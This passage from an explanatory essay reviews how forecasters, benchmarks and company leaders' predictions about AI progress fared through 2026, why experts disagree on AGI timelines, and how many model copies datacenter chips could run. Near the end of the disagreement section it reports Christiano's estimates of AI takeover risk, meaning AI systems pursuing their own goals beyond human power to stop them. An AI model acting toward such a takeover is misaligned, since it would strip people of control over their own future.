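| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Faster AI progress raises all four scores, so the forecasters' errors were closer to one large mistake than to four separate ones. If the four questions had been independent, the superforecasters' figures would have implied a chance of about 1 in 32,000 that all four outcomes would occur, and the experts' figures about 1 in 500.

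Across all 38 questions the two groups were about equally accurate, and both were too optimistic about green technology. Individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, assuming no change and continuing the current trend. The groups' medians did better, but the Forecasting Research Institute found no evidence that they beat the trend line.

Trend lines have also worked for predicting how well AI can forecast. In October 2025, the institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* extended a straight line to project that AI would match superforecasters in late 2026. By the summer of 2026, the institute judged that this had probably happened (*AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*).

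People who expected rapid progress forecast benchmark results more accurately. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* scores the forecasts of 421 people who answered a survey by AI Digest, a website that explains AI trends. Half of them expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2030. Their median forecasts were close for most benchmarks, but they expected only about half the revenue that AI companies reached. Some forecasts of rapid progress were too high. In Metaculus' *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath by December 31st 2025?* (2024), the median forecast from 15 people was 65.7%, well above the result.

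The next table sets these forecasts beside some from superforecasters and from the experts on the LEAP panel.

| Question | Forecasters | Median | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, end of 2025 | AI Digest respondents | 40% | 40.7% |
| FrontierMath, end of 2025 | Metaculus users | 65.7% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software), end of 2025 | AI Digest respondents | 88% | 80.9% |
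| Cybench (cybersecurity contests), end of 2025 | AI Digest respondents | 62% | 82% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, end of 2025 | AI Digest respondents | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (hard programming problems), 2026 | LEAP experts | 14% | At least 33%, soon after the survey closed |
| 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | LEAP experts | 3.4 hours | 3.1 hours by May 2026 |
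| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | Superforecasters | $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |

The final revenue figure comes from Todd's October 2026 review. He concluded that superforecasters and the public had underestimated the previous 18 months of progress most, that AI experts had also underestimated it, and that company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. Todd is a LEAP panelist who argued in early 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility, so he is also grading his own forecasts. He does report his failures, including his forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026. That was higher than most panelists expected, but AI passed it a year early.

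Most of Todd's figures match the original results, with two qualifications. He gives a LiveCodeBench Pro score of 53% by the end of 2025, while the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* gives 33%. A reader's comment on that report says the test has only 15 problems, so if both scores come from sets of that size, they differ by three problems. Both scores are at least as high as the 33% that the median expert had expected by the end of 2030.

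Todd also writes that AI had already reached the panel's forecast for the 80% time horizon in April. The Forecasting Research Institute dates the result to 8 May, when METR published a horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview. That exceeded the public's median forecast of 3 hours, but not the experts' 3.4 hours or the superforecasters' 3.5 hours. The May result alone doesn't show that the panel was too cautious, but it will have been if a later model has passed those figures by the end of December.

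The largest error was about when AI would solve a long-standing open mathematical problem. The AI Impacts respondents' median forecast was about 2054, but AI appears to have done it in September 2026. Todd had given this a 7% chance by the end of 2027. The experts in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. This assessment is provisional until mathematicians validate the proof, but OpenAI also claims to have solved hundreds of lesser open problems, some of which may be enough to settle the AI Impacts question.

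Todd gives two reasons for his errors. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he forecast a pace halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also read benchmark scores as if they rose in a straight line. Scores usually follow a curve on which going from 2% to 4% is as large a step as going from 10% to 20%, so a rapid rise may be close even when scores are low.

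### How *AI 2027* has fared

*AI 2027* included numerical predictions in its scenario so that they could be checked later. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, early 2026) estimated that progress in 2025 was about 65% as fast as the scenario had predicted.

The scenario's accuracy varied widely by measure. It predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the actual best score was only 74.5%. OpenAI was valued at $500 billion in October, a level the scenario's leading company reached in June. AI's help with research was also behind the forecast, mainly because the authors had lowered their estimate of how much it was helping when the scenario began. Computing power was mostly on pace, and OpenAI's revenue of about $20 billion slightly exceeded the predicted $18 billion.

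The overall grade depends on how the graders combine these results. Seven of the 15 predictions concerned computing power, so counting every prediction equally raises the average to 75%. The 80% time horizon was either slightly ahead of the scenario or at two-thirds of its pace, because the graph published with *AI 2027* contained an error and didn't match the model behind it.

An outside check, *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025), was more favorable. It counted a SWE-bench Verified score of 82% from late September, which Claude Sonnet 4.5 had reached by making many attempts in parallel, and concluded that the scenario was off by only weeks. A commenter replied that progress was a third slower than predicted, because the score had risen 12 points in six months and AI-2027 had forecast 15 in five.

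In August 2026 Lifland and colleagues raised the grade to between 70% and 90%, partly because they dropped the benchmark predictions for mid-2025 and the computing predictions for late 2025. Revenue had moved further ahead of the scenario. According to Todd, the largest AI company in the scenario had annual revenue of $38 billion in September 2026, when Anthropic's was around $65 billion.

The scenario was furthest off on public concern about AI, which had hardly risen in the survey the authors used. In the scenario, China merges its AI projects into a national effort by mid-2026, but it had not done so. AI companies were also less secure than predicted. AI's help with research was still behind the scenario in August, but METR's November assessment, if correct, puts Anthropic ahead of the scenario on that measure.

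Another test of the scenario comes at the end of December, when a model trajectory that matches its pace would have an 80% time horizon of about three working weeks. To reach that from the 3.1 hours METR published in May, the horizon would have to double roughly every six weeks, far faster than any measured trend.

### What company leaders predicted

Leaders of AI companies have better information than outsiders, but bold forecasts help them raise money. When they say something will happen in six months, Todd suggests expecting it in six to 18 months.

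In March 2025 Amodei predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months, and essentially all of it within a year. The six-month deadline passed in September. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research judged that the prediction had not come true, although the question of what counts as code complicated the answer. Intelligibberish's *AI Predictions Six Months Later* (2026), a scorecard on an anonymous website, complains that the claim was later narrowed to code written at Anthropic.

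Even a correct figure for AI's share of code would have been a poor measure of productivity. When Greenblatt wrote his review, AI was probably writing most of the code that Anthropic's engineers kept, but the engineers estimated that it made them only 20–40% faster.

Elon Musk, who runs xAI, has a worse record. In April 2024 he said AI smarter than the smartest human would probably arrive the next year, or within two years. Intelligibberish reports that he has predicted AGI "within the next year" for several years running. A forecaster who repeats this prediction every year will eventually be right if AGI ever arrives, but nobody could have used the earlier forecasts to plan.

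Amodei's longer-range forecasts have been more stable. *The case for AGI by 2030* quotes his 2023 forecast that within two or three years a model might seem like a generally well-educated person in an hour's conversation. This was arguably right, though he didn't name a test that could settle it. In early 2025 he expected the country of geniuses "possibly by 2026 or 2027" and almost certainly by 2030.

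In March 2025, Anthropic made a narrower official forecast, that powerful AI would arrive in late 2026 or early 2027. To make this testable, Greenblatt said the forecast would be clearly false if AI obviously could not automate research or remote office work by the start of July 2027. He then worked backwards, speeding up the *AI 2027* timeline to identify what would have to happen first.

| Date | What the forecast would require inside the company |
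|---|---|
| March 2026 | Research engineers work 1.8 times as fast, and AI usually completes tasks that take a day |
| June 2026 | Almost 3 times as fast, with tasks of two weeks |
| September 2026 | About 5 times as fast, with tasks of many months |
| December 2026 | AI does all or nearly all research engineering |
| February 2027 | AI does all or nearly all AI research |
| March 2027 | Powerful AI exists |

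The fourfold gain in speed that Anthropic's employees reported in April 2026 is ahead of this schedule, though METR gives such polls little weight. AI seems far behind the schedule on task length. In October, OpenAI's agents succeeded at about a third of research tasks lasting four to eight hours. Under the schedule, AI would by then usually finish engineering work that takes many months.

Greenblatt's sceptical forecast was also too slow. He used METR's trend to predict a 50% time horizon of 16 hours and an 80% time horizon of three hours by the end of 2026, and Claude Mythos Preview reached both by May. Anthropic's forecast therefore hasn't failed yet, but it now depends on AI going from assisting researchers to replacing them in a little over half a year. Todd's correction would extend the March 2025 forecast for powerful AI to as late as 2030 or early 2031. But he based the correction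 on claims about the near future, so it may not hold over several years.

### Why accuracy on benchmarks may not carry over

Epoch AI found that respondents to the AI Digest survey who expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 predicted the 2025 benchmarks about as accurately as those who expected it later. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that several of the staff behind *AI 2027* ranked highly, including Kokotajlo at 41st of 413, but it lists only staff who agreed to be named.

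A good record of forecasting FrontierMath scores is little reason to trust someone's date for AGI, because two people can expect the same scores and disagree about what they mean. Lifland and Ege Erdil, an economist who expects AGI to take decades, differ mainly over how much can be inferred from benchmarks about progress towards it. In the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute similarly found no correlation between people's accuracy on short-term questions and their views on long-term risks.

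In January 2026, Cotra made ten predictions that went beyond benchmarks, and she scored them in August in Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026). For each kind of work, she had given AI about an 80% chance of managing one task by the end of the year and about a 20% chance of managing a harder one. By August, AI was well ahead of her forecast in mathematics, and several systems had achieved perfect scores at the 2026 Mathematical Olympiad. But she found no clear case of an AI organising a child's birthday party from start to finish, and organising a 100-guest wedding was far beyond what AI could do.

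Overall, the milestones were arriving 30–50% faster than she had expected. She did not think this should automatically raise her probability of full research automation, partly because tasks that are easy to specify are also easier for AI.

Forecasts of AI's wider effects have either been more accurate or predicted too much change. Todd and most other forecasters expected no large impact on GDP or employment by now, and there has been none. The AI Digest respondents expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem by the end of 2025, but the figure was about 0.6%. In *AI Is Looking More and More Like a Normal Technology*, Hanania accepts that people who predicted rapid improvement in AI were right, and asks why the growth and job losses haven't followed. The main exception is AI revenue, which grew faster than even bullish forecasters expected.

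It was also easy to be right by predicting that GDP would hardly change, so that success is weak evidence of how accurate the same forecasters would be after AI could do most jobs.

Many other claims are too imprecise to score. Marcus, in *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, calls projections of imminent AGI "widely off the mark", but most of the projections that give a date have not reached it yet. *Situational Awareness a two-year scorecard* (2026) grades eight predictions from a 2024 essay by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, who expected AGI by 2027. Three were on track, one was wrong and four could not yet be decided. The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, counts 33 of its 69 past predictions as correct and 13 as partly correct. Because the predictions had no probabilities attached, a reader can't tell whether that is a good record. Someone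 who makes only daring predictions should often be wrong.

Few forecasts of AGI itself include both a probability and an early deadline. In one from the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave a 1% chance that Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that AGI exists, and domain experts gave 9%.

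## Why do informed forecasters still disagree?

In late November 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo and the economist Ege Erdil compared their forecasts on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast (Patel 2026, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*). Kokotajlo gave more than a 50% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, and Erdil gave about 20%. They agreed that this was not a huge difference and that even Erdil's figure called for serious planning. But Kokotajlo expects superintelligence in 2027, while Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040.

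Some of the gap between forecasts comes from comparing different milestones. The rest comes from disagreements about how AI learns, how far its best skills carry over to other work, and how much the world outside AI companies will slow it down.

### Do language models lack something that scaling will not supply?

Yann LeCun, who was chief AI scientist at Meta until late 2025, has argued for years that language models will not reach human-level intelligence, because text is a poor source of knowledge about the world. People have a world model, an internal picture of how things behave, which they use to predict what will happen if they let go of a glass. LeCun estimates that a four-year-old has taken in at least as much data through the eyes as the largest language models get from text.

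He has also made a mathematical argument. A language model writes its answer one piece at a time, so an early mistake can spoil everything that follows. If each step has a chance *e* of an error from which the model can't recover, then after *n* steps:

**Chance of a correct answer = (1 − e)^n**

If the chance of a mistake at each step, *e*, is 1%, the chance of finishing without one is 37% after 100 steps and less than 0.01% after 1,000. But a model that corrects 99 of every 100 mistakes cuts *e* to 0.01% and succeeds about 90% of the time over 1,000 steps. METR's 50% time horizon grew from under four minutes to about 12 hours in three years, which would be hard to explain if models could not correct themselves. That growth is weaker evidence against LeCun's point about world models, because METR's tasks take place on a computer.

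The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus thinks that neural networks fail unpredictably on cases unlike their training data, and that AI must combine them with systems that handle explicit rules and facts. He still rejects projections of imminent AGI. AI companies already use some combinations of this kind, such as models that write mathematical proofs for a separate program to check. If those count, AGI could arrive sooner than Marcus expects even if he is right about what it requires.

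Two co-founders of OpenAI made related criticisms in late 2025, in interviews listed on Patel's podcast page. Andrej Karpathy thought AGI was still a decade away, though he called the remaining problems tractable. Ilya Sutskever said that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". According to Twyman's personal blog, *Daily AI Report from D.C*, Karpathy had tried newer coding agents by December and wrote that his profession was being "dramatically refactored". He had changed his mind about programming but did not give a new date for AGI.

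Patel's own objection in 2025 was that models lack continual learning, the ability to keep improving at a job while doing it. A new employee who misreads a client's wishes in the first week will usually do better by the tenth. A language model's weights are normally fixed after training, so it keeps such a lesson only while the relevant text is in its input. Patel concluded that AGI was not close, but he expected very fast change once AI could learn continually. Patel (2025) points out that copies of an AI could pool what they learned in different jobs, so one system would in effect learn every job at once and might become superintelligent without further advances in algorithms.

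Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, used AI companies' behaviour as evidence. The companies were paying a supply chain of firms to build practice environments that taught AI models to use a web browser or build financial models in Excel. Patel argued that this approach was doomed if they were close to an AI that learned as people do, because such an AI could learn Excel on the job.

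Amodei answered Patel on the podcast early in 2026. According to *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Amodei called the difference between human and machine learning an interesting puzzle that probably doesn't matter. People start life with abilities shaped by evolution, while a language model starts blank and needs more data. Once trained, the model can also learn from the text it is given, which Amodei places somewhere between human short-term and long-term learning. Mowshowitz adds that a model that learned on the job would lose those lessons if its developer replaced it two months later.

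A direct test would be to let an AI work at one company for six months and then compare it with a fresh copy of the same model that had only the written notes. If the experienced copy did much better, the objection would be much weaker. If the two copies performed alike but AI could still take over a wide range of jobs, continual learning would not matter much. So far neither has clearly happened. On 24 November 2026, less than two weeks after predicting superintelligence by 2030, Patel (2026) still argued in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* that missing learning abilities make models less productive. He thinks it is "totally wrong" to look at a system like GPT-6 and assume it could automate all white-collar work.

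### Does skill at checkable tasks carry over to messy work?

The most striking results of 2026 were in mathematics. Mowshowitz reports in *AI #189* that in October OpenAI released solutions to 90 of the top 500 open problems, using an average of three hours of computation on each. In November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, said that he and Claude had found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* describes the claim as unverified. Mowshowitz, in *AI #196*, treats it as proved and reports that Anthropic used Claude to shorten the proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. The proof is written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step.

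That check may also make mathematics a poor guide to other work. No program can score a decision to close a factory, because the results may take years to appear and people may still disagree about whether the decision was right.

Amodei sees plenty of generalisation from tasks with clear answers to tasks without them, and he gave a 90% chance that the "country of geniuses" would exist within ten years. Much of his remaining doubt concerns work that can't be verified. Even if the geniuses never arrive, he expects AI to do everything that can be checked, which he says includes all of software engineering. Mowshowitz mostly agrees, and notes that a messy job often contains many parts that someone can check separately. For example, a marketing plan has no right answer, but someone can check whether its budget adds up.

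The opposing case relies on how AI performs when companies use it for their own work. Naam estimates that agents at Google and OpenAI can reliably do only tasks that take a person minutes. He considers the original *AI 2027* scenario too high by a factor of more than 100, but he acknowledges that exponential growth would make up a hundredfold error in about seven doublings. His argument for long timelines therefore depends on his finding that the gap between benchmarks and real work keeps growing.

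Greenblatt's evidence from the spring suggests otherwise. In Redwood Research's analysis, the gap between METR's tasks and ordinary tasks inside AI companies was only two- or threefold and did not seem to be growing quickly. The two estimates conflict less than they appear to, partly because Greenblatt was writing about tasks that AI completes half the time and Naam about tasks it completes 80% of the time. OpenAI's agents have improved much faster by the first standard than by the second. Naam's figures also come from months later.

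Greenblatt also made a mistake that supports the sceptics' case. He had expected the time horizon on easily verified software tasks to be about four times as long as METR's, but found it was 20 times as long. AI's progress on easily verified work was therefore much further ahead of its progress elsewhere than a well-informed forecaster had thought.

If skills carry over, models should improve at work that can't be tested automatically about as fast as they have improved at mathematics. So far, the evidence from 2026 mostly goes against this. No model met the standard that Epoch AI expects of its own staff, and Mowshowitz, reviewing the last week of November, described AI as still remarkably bad at writing. But these findings concern the level AI has reached, and we would need repeated tests on the same messy work to see how fast it is improving.

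### Would automating AI research quickly lead to general ability?

Until this year Patel would have put superintelligence at least "the better part of a decade" away. On 13 November Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, gave a new forecast in two steps:

1. AI will be as good as the best humans at AI research within a couple of years, and possibly within a couple of months.
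2. Automated research will then compress so much progress into a single year that AI will soon match the best human experts in every field. He expects this by 2030, and considers it plausible as early as 2027.

He reached this view largely by watching AI improve in domains where answers can be verified, and considering what that implied for AI research. Researchers can train a model and measure how well it performs, so parts of their work are more like mathematics than like running a company. He can therefore expect superintelligence soon while still believing that current models lack an important ability, learning on the job. AI can improve algorithms without that ability, and the improved algorithms might then provide it.

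Paul Christiano reached a similar conclusion. He helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, the method behind ChatGPT, and was head of safety at the US government's main AI agency from 2024 to 2026. In 2022 he put the chance of a "singularity" by 2030 at about 15%. In November 2026 he told Patel there was about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if developers did not slow down (Mowshowitz, 2026, *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*). Two developments in the previous two months had changed his mind: AI's results on research problems in mathematics and computer science, and what Anthropic and METR reported about the pace of progress at Anthropic.

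His best argument is a response to economists who warn that ideas will get harder to find and that experiments will run short of computing power. Both problems already affected Anthropic during the period METR studied, yet progress still roughly doubled. Anyone who expects these problems to stop the acceleration has to explain why they will matter much more in the next year than they did in the last.

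AI may not have caused most of the doubling. Naam reports that Alex Imas and Luis Garicano find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of it. METR disagrees. According to Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, a hiring spree, new data or a research breakthrough may have started the acceleration but cannot explain why it has lasted. The public can't judge between these views while most of METR's evidence for AI's share remains redacted.

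Erdil objects to the second of Patel's steps. In 2025, he and Matthew Barnett argued that most of AI's economic value would come from automating ordinary work throughout the economy, and that research needs a wider range of abilities than people assume. A scientist handles equipment, keeps track of a project for months and persuades colleagues to help. By the time AI can do all of that, it should already be doing many other jobs. Erdil also thought that each major new ability had needed an enormous increase in computing power and data, which the rest of the economy has to pay for.

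On this view, an AI that can improve training algorithms very quickly might remain a poor doctor or manager, because it lacks experience that nobody has recorded. Patel's forecast depends on automated researchers either collecting that experience quickly or finding methods that need much less of it.

The most helpful evidence would come from inside a company whose research has sped up. If the speed-up leads to general ability, the company's newest models should also be improving faster at messy work. METR's estimate of a doubling covers only well-specified tasks, so it supports Patel's first step much more than his second.

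### How slowly do institutions adopt what exists?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, gave the best-known case for gradual change in their April 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology". They expect AI to transform the economy, but over decades. They separate three processes that forecasts often merge: researchers improve AI methods, companies build products with them, and people and institutions change how they work to make use of the products. They argue that each process has its own speed limit, and that improving AI methods faster does little to help people and institutions adapt sooner.

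Electricity is their main historical example. Almost 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first power station, electric motors had hardly raised productivity. A factory gained little by swapping its steam engine for one big electric motor. The gains came when owners redesigned their buildings and production lines around many small motors, and retrained their workers.

Adoption is even slower where mistakes could kill people. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a tool for predicting sepsis that seemed accurate in its developer's own tests. In hospitals, it missed two-thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. Failures like this give hospitals and regulators good reason to demand long trials, however well the next system does on a benchmark.

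Reports from late 2026 fit this picture. Mowshowitz's *AI #193* quotes the head of the freight company Flexport, who heard from a large European logistics firm that it could not use AI because of German works councils, which represent employees. Another commentator said that only about 50% of the 500 largest American companies had adopted AI, and that spending was very low. Dean Ball of OpenAI said he still occasionally meets companies among the top 100 that don't use coding agents at all. These are anecdotes from people who talk to many companies, so they are better evidence that slow adopters exist than of how common they are.

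Some companies are trying to move faster. Cisco plans to have a team of two rewrite 98% of its old code within two years, and has given the team's leader four weeks and unlimited use of AI to show it can be done. If projects like this succeed, competitors will have a strong reason to copy them.

A sufficiently capable AI could also plan and carry out much of its own introduction, whereas factory owners had to work out how to use electric motors themselves. Adoption would be faster still if copies of the AI pooled their experience, as Patel argued in 2025. Whether this happens depends on AI's abilities, so the dispute about adoption is partly a dispute about continual learning.

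Slow adoption also has little bearing on some forecasts. AI companies use their own models as soon as the models work, and they don't need permission from institutions such as hospitals to automate AI research. Someone could accept every example that Narayanan and Kapoor give and still expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027. But Narayanan and Kapoor also made a prediction about ability. They said that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events, especially teams of people using simple software. The Forecasting Research Institute now thinks that AI has probably matched superforecasters. If AI clearly outperformed the best human teams, that would show that Narayanan and Kapoor had underestimated how capable it could become.

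Employment, output and hours worked would be the best evidence about adoption, and GDP has hardly moved, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect. AI revenue has grown faster than almost anyone forecast, and it isn't clear they would have expected that. In November Patel asked Christiano why revenue growth was slowing if AI progress had doubled. A long slowdown in revenue while models kept improving would strongly support Narayanan and Kapoor's view.

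### How much of the disagreement is real?

The table sets out five positions. The reasons given for Erdil and for Narayanan and Kapoor come from their 2025 arguments.

| Forecaster | Milestone | Forecast | Condition | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo, November 2026 | AI more competent than any human expert | More than 50% before 2029 | No deliberate slowdown, in his group's forecasts | AI already speeds up AI research |
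| Christiano, November 2026 | Superintelligence able to overthrow a government | About 1 in 3 within a year | Developers do not slow down | Results in mathematics and METR's findings |
| Patel, November 2026 | AI at least as good as the best experts in every field | By 2030, plausibly 2027 | None stated | Automated research will compress years of progress into one |
| Erdil, November 2026 | Full automation | Median 2040, with about 20% for an intelligence explosion before 2029 | None stated | Automation needs many abilities, and inputs from the whole economy |
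| Narayanan and Kapoor, April 2025 | AI transforms the economy | Decades | None stated | Institutions change slowly |

Christiano and Kokotajlo nearly agree when their forecasts cover the same period. If the chance of superintelligence is one in three each year, the chance over two years is 1 − (2/3)², or 56%, close to Kokotajlo's figure for the period before 2029. This comparison is rough because the annual chance might well change.

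Erdil's 20% for the same period reflects a real disagreement, since his odds of an early intelligence explosion are at most a quarter of Kokotajlo's. His 2040 date is a poor measure of that disagreement because full automation, read plainly, includes physical work, which could take years longer.

Narayanan and Kapoor's forecast of "decades" is also about a later event than the other forecasts. If AI matched every human expert in 2029 but economic output grew slowly for the next 20 years, Patel would be right about AI's abilities, and Narayanan and Kapoor would be right about its effects. The two views would conflict only if expert-level AI could speed up its own adoption.

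News reports have also blurred Christiano's forecast. In his lectures, published with an introduction by the podcast 80,000 Hours as *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, Christiano (2026) warned of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years" and a meaningful risk within six to 12 months. By takeover he means that AI systems pursuing their own goals would decide what happens on Earth, and people would be unable to stop them. He does not predict that this will happen within a year, but he told Patel that the risk over the next year was closer to 10% than to 1%, and significantly above 10% if developers went ahead at full speed.

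He also thinks that building AI as fast and as easily as possible would make takeover about 50% likely. Multiplying that by his one-in-three chance of superintelligence gives about 17% for the year, which fits what he told Patel. He says that none of these numbers comes from a quantitative model or a set of comparable events, and calls them expressions of opinion.

Different starting beliefs explain some of the remaining disagreement. Suppose three people gave AGI by 2030 a 5%, 20% and 50% chance, and then saw evidence that was three times as likely if AGI arrives by 2030 as if it doesn't. They should move to about 14%, 43% and 75%. All three have responded correctly to the same evidence, but they are further apart in percentage points than before.

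How far forecasters should move their dates also depends on what they already expected. Mowshowitz made only minor changes after METR's assessment, because Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing this pace for months. He thinks many of those who changed their dates in November were correcting for not having believed the companies earlier. He agrees they moved in the right direction but worries that some now expect superintelligence in 2027.

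Erdil has changed his forecast too. In April 2025 he and Tamay Besiroglu appeared on Patel's podcast in an episode titled "AGI is Still 30 Years Away", and his median for full automation is now 14 years away. LeCun and Marcus have not changed their positions. They object to the method itself, so a better score from a language model gives them little reason to change their dates. This also makes it harder to say what would prove them wrong.

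### Incentives and selection

AI companies benefit when investors believe that very powerful AI is near. Mowshowitz notes in *AI #195* that Anthropic first sold shares to the public in November, the same month that many forecasters shortened their timelines. This financial incentive is a good reason to discount the dates Anthropic's executives predict. It explains much less about METR, which took no payment and, according to Mowshowitz, had not expected to find a substantial acceleration.

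Forecasters' motives can be hard to judge. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote in November that "superintelligence is arriving", which may help a company that sells AI. In the same post he warned that people could lose control of it and asked the industry to change course, which could lead to regulation of Meta. Christiano sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation but was speaking for himself. He also leads a research centre working on a backup plan in case today's safety methods fail, and short timelines make that work seem more urgent.

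Sceptics have interests as well. LeCun left Meta to start a company that develops world models, so he gains if investors decide that language models are a dead end. Erdil and Besiroglu co-founded Mechanize, which builds practice environments for training AI to do jobs and would lose business if AI could soon learn those jobs by itself. Academics and commentators who have spent years criticising AI hype would lose some standing if the hype proved correct.

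Selection may distort the debate more than money does. People who think AGI is close are more likely to spend years forecasting it, so most of the detailed models come from people who already took short timelines seriously. They also influence one another. Patel thanks Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, for working with him on significant parts of his November essay, and Patel interviewed Christiano, Kokotajlo and Erdil the same month. When several people in one small circle change their predicted dates within a few weeks, largely because of the same report, their agreement is weaker evidence than if they had reached it independently.

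People outside that circle see different evidence. One reader who used AI all day at work saw nothing like what the essay described, and asked Patel whether he had "a real job" in which he did the same. Programmers at AI companies spend their days on the kind of work AI does best, while most other workers see it try tasks that nobody has trained it to do.

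## How many AI workers could datacenters run?

The effects of expert-level AI would depend partly on how many copies could work at once. Amodei claims that the hardware used to train powerful AI could run millions of copies, each at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. The arithmetic supports millions of copies, but the same chips could not run that many at the highest speeds.

### From chips to copies

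A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. To produce a token, it performs about two operations for each active parameter, meaning each parameter it uses for that token. Many large models use only a fraction of their parameters at a time. The number of copies that a set of chips can run is:

**Copies = usable FLOP per second ÷ (2 × active parameters × tokens per second per copy)**

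Suppose a company has a million chips that each perform 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, about the speed of an Nvidia H100. If generating text uses 10% of that capacity, that is 10²⁰ FLOP per second. A model with 100 billion active parameters needs 10¹³ FLOP per second to write 50 tokens per second, so the chips could run 10 million copies. If the model has 1 trillion active parameters, they could run 1 million.

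Companies rarely publish the inputs to this formula. Epoch AI guessed that GPT-5 had between 50 billion and 300 billion active parameters and that generating text used 5–30% of a chip's capacity. It also estimated human thinking speed at 380 words per minute, or about 8 tokens per second. Each row below changes one input to the example.

| Change | 100 billion active parameters | 1 trillion |
|---|---|---|
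| None | 10 million copies | 1 million |
| Chips run at 5% of capacity | 5 million | 500,000 |
| Chips run at 30% of capacity | 30 million | 3 million |
| 10 times human thinking speed (83 tokens per second) | 6 million | 600,000 |
| 100 times human thinking speed (830 tokens per second) | 600,000 | 60,000 |
| Chips that perform 10¹⁶ FLOP per second | 100 million | 10 million |

The last row is close to the peak of Nvidia's newer GB200 when it calculates with low-precision numbers.

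Running copies very fast also wastes hardware. A chip has to read the model's parameters from memory at every step, and it can use each read to generate tokens for many users at once. Serving fewer users makes each copy faster but leaves more of the processor idle.

The speed of a single copy is also limited. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) modelled racks of 72 chips running Kimi K2.6, an open model with a trillion total parameters. After comparing the results with real tests, it estimated a fixed delay of about 5 milliseconds per step, which allows at most 200 steps per second. A small helper model can guess several tokens ahead for the main model to check. If each step then yields three tokens, a copy could reach 600 tokens per second, about 70 times human thinking speed. A model like Kimi on that hardware would therefore fall short of the top of Amodei's range.

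Amodei's claim is about the chips that trained the model. According to Epoch AI, the largest known training run, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If it lasted 100 days, the chips delivered about 6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per second. That would be enough to run 6 million copies of the smaller model in the table, or 600,000 of the larger one, at 50 tokens per second each. These figures are probably too high, because chips usually do more useful work per second in training than in generating text.

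### Memory and reasoning

The formula leaves out memory. As a model reads, it stores results for each token in a cache so that it doesn't have to process the text again. For Kimi K2.6, the cache takes about 280 megabytes for 8,000 tokens and 4.5 gigabytes for 128,000. The chip has to read the whole cache to generate each new token.

Epoch AI estimated how much text all 3.4 million GB200 and GB300 chips sold by the end of 2025 could produce with this model. These chips provided about 40% of the world's AI computing power.

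| Input per request | Output tokens per second | Copies at 50 tokens per second |
|---|---|---|
| 8,000 tokens | 20 billion | 400 million |
| 25,000 tokens | 6 billion | 120 million |
| 128,000 tokens | 500 million | 10 million |

Making the input 16 times as long cuts the number of copies by a factor of 40. This may overstate the effect for AI agents, because in the estimate, the chips reprocess the whole input for every 1,000 tokens of output. The chip research firm SemiAnalysis explains that in a long session, an agent can reuse the cache for most of its context if there is room to store it. But *Heterogeneous Computing* (2026) describes how memory can fill up while much of the chip's processing power is still idle.

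A newer Epoch AI index assumes that each agent has 262,000 tokens already in its cache. Li reports in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that, on this measure, the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing power grew 2.6-fold. Nvidia's newer chips account for most of the difference, since they are much better at moving and storing data. *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), a Russian trade report on the index, cautions that the newest chips achieved only about half the predicted output in a test with a real model, and that Epoch AI expects growth to slow because the next generation of chips is a smaller improvement.

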